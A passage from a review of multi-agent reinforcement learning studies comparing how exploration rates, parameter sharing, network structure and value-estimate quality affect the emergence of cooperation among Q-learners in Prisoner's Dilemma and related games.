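An older experiment shows both effects within one group. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) let deep Q-learners see everyone's last move and choose whom to play in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With random partners, all learned to defect. With free choice, they first learned to seek out cooperators and exploit them, then to retaliate, and after about 15,000 episodes most played tit-for-tat. With higher exploration, the group moved through these stages faster but ended with less cooperation. With very low exploration, the group did not reach cooperation even in twice as many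 episodes.

Tit-for-tat is unstable between two fixed partners who remember both players' moves from the last round. In this setting, though, defectors also lost future partners, and agents saw only the other player's last move, so they could not play win-stay, lose-shift.

### Why the results differ

The table summarises what more exploration did in each design.

| Study | What agents respond to | What exploration changes | Effect of more exploration |
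|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | both players' last moves | single moves | cooperation less likely, none at ε = 0.2 |
| Geng and colleagues | state of the environment | action probabilities, permanently | cooperation from every start, then less |
| Weng and Lee | own and neighbours' last moves | single moves, fading over training | steadily less cooperation |
| Li and colleagues | own last move | single moves, at a rate set by reputation | slightly more, then less, then about 50% |
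| Song and colleagues | partner's signal | whole strategies | more up to about 0.001, then less |
| Anastassacos and colleagues | partner's last move | single moves and choice of partner | faster start, less cooperation at the end |

The results differ partly because the agents would behave differently without exploration. Exploration helped agents that were stuck in defection, as in the games studied by Geng, Song, Anastassacos and their respective colleagues. Weng and Lee's agents already cooperated at the lowest exploration level, so more exploration could help them little. Bertrand and colleagues' agents escaped defection because of their initial values, so exploration could only hinder cooperation.

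**Parameter sharing** explains less than Weng and Lee suggest. Bertrand and colleagues' agents share one table and learn to cooperate, and the deep Q-networks in the same paper also learn to cooperate through self-play. Li and colleagues' agents share nothing, and they too cooperate less at intermediate exploration rates. Sharing may still do harm when hundreds of agents in different surroundings use one network. Testing this would require running Weng and Lee's grid with a separate learner for every agent, since using ten groups only partly removes the sharing.

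**The network** does not explain the opposite effects either, because exploration raised cooperation on Song and colleagues' grid and lowered it on Weng and Lee's. The network does affect how much agents cooperate, though. In Weng and Lee's tests, cooperation was low at every exploration level on a small-world network, while three other networks gave nearly identical results to one another. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) reports that Q-learners cooperated most with about three or four neighbours. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives the largest group size at which cooperation is stable in a game where players contribute to a common pool and defection can degrade the environment. With the paper's settings, that size is four.

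Memory and state determine whether cooperation can benefit agents at all. But agents in both Geng and colleagues' study and Weng and Lee's see more than their own payoffs, so this alone cannot explain the difference between the results. Weng and Lee's two signals reversed the decline in their system, so information about the stage of training is a better candidate explanation.

Timing can reverse the result within a single model. In Geng and colleagues' game with a discount factor of 0.9, agents that start at a very high η and slowly reduce it end up cooperating, because cooperating is slightly better when both players choose at random. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is slightly worse, and the same schedule leads to defection. Weng and Lee found a decline at every discount factor they tried, so patience does not explain their result, but they did not test constant exploration.

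The remaining candidate explanation is the quality of the value estimates. Geng and colleagues' agents know the true values, while Weng and Lee's network learns from its agents' last 100 rounds, during which everyone's behaviour was changing. Randomness in learning can also help cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that Q-learners in a stag hunt escape mutual defection faster when they learn from smaller samples, and *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) cites other work in which such fluctuations promote cooperation. None of these studies puts a shared deep network into Geng and colleagues' game or gives Weng and Lee's agents exact values, so whether estimation errors cause the collapse is still unknown. Such a test would also need a common scale for exploration, because a temperature η of 1.5 is small beside a value gap of 24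 but would be very large for a network whose gap is close to zero.
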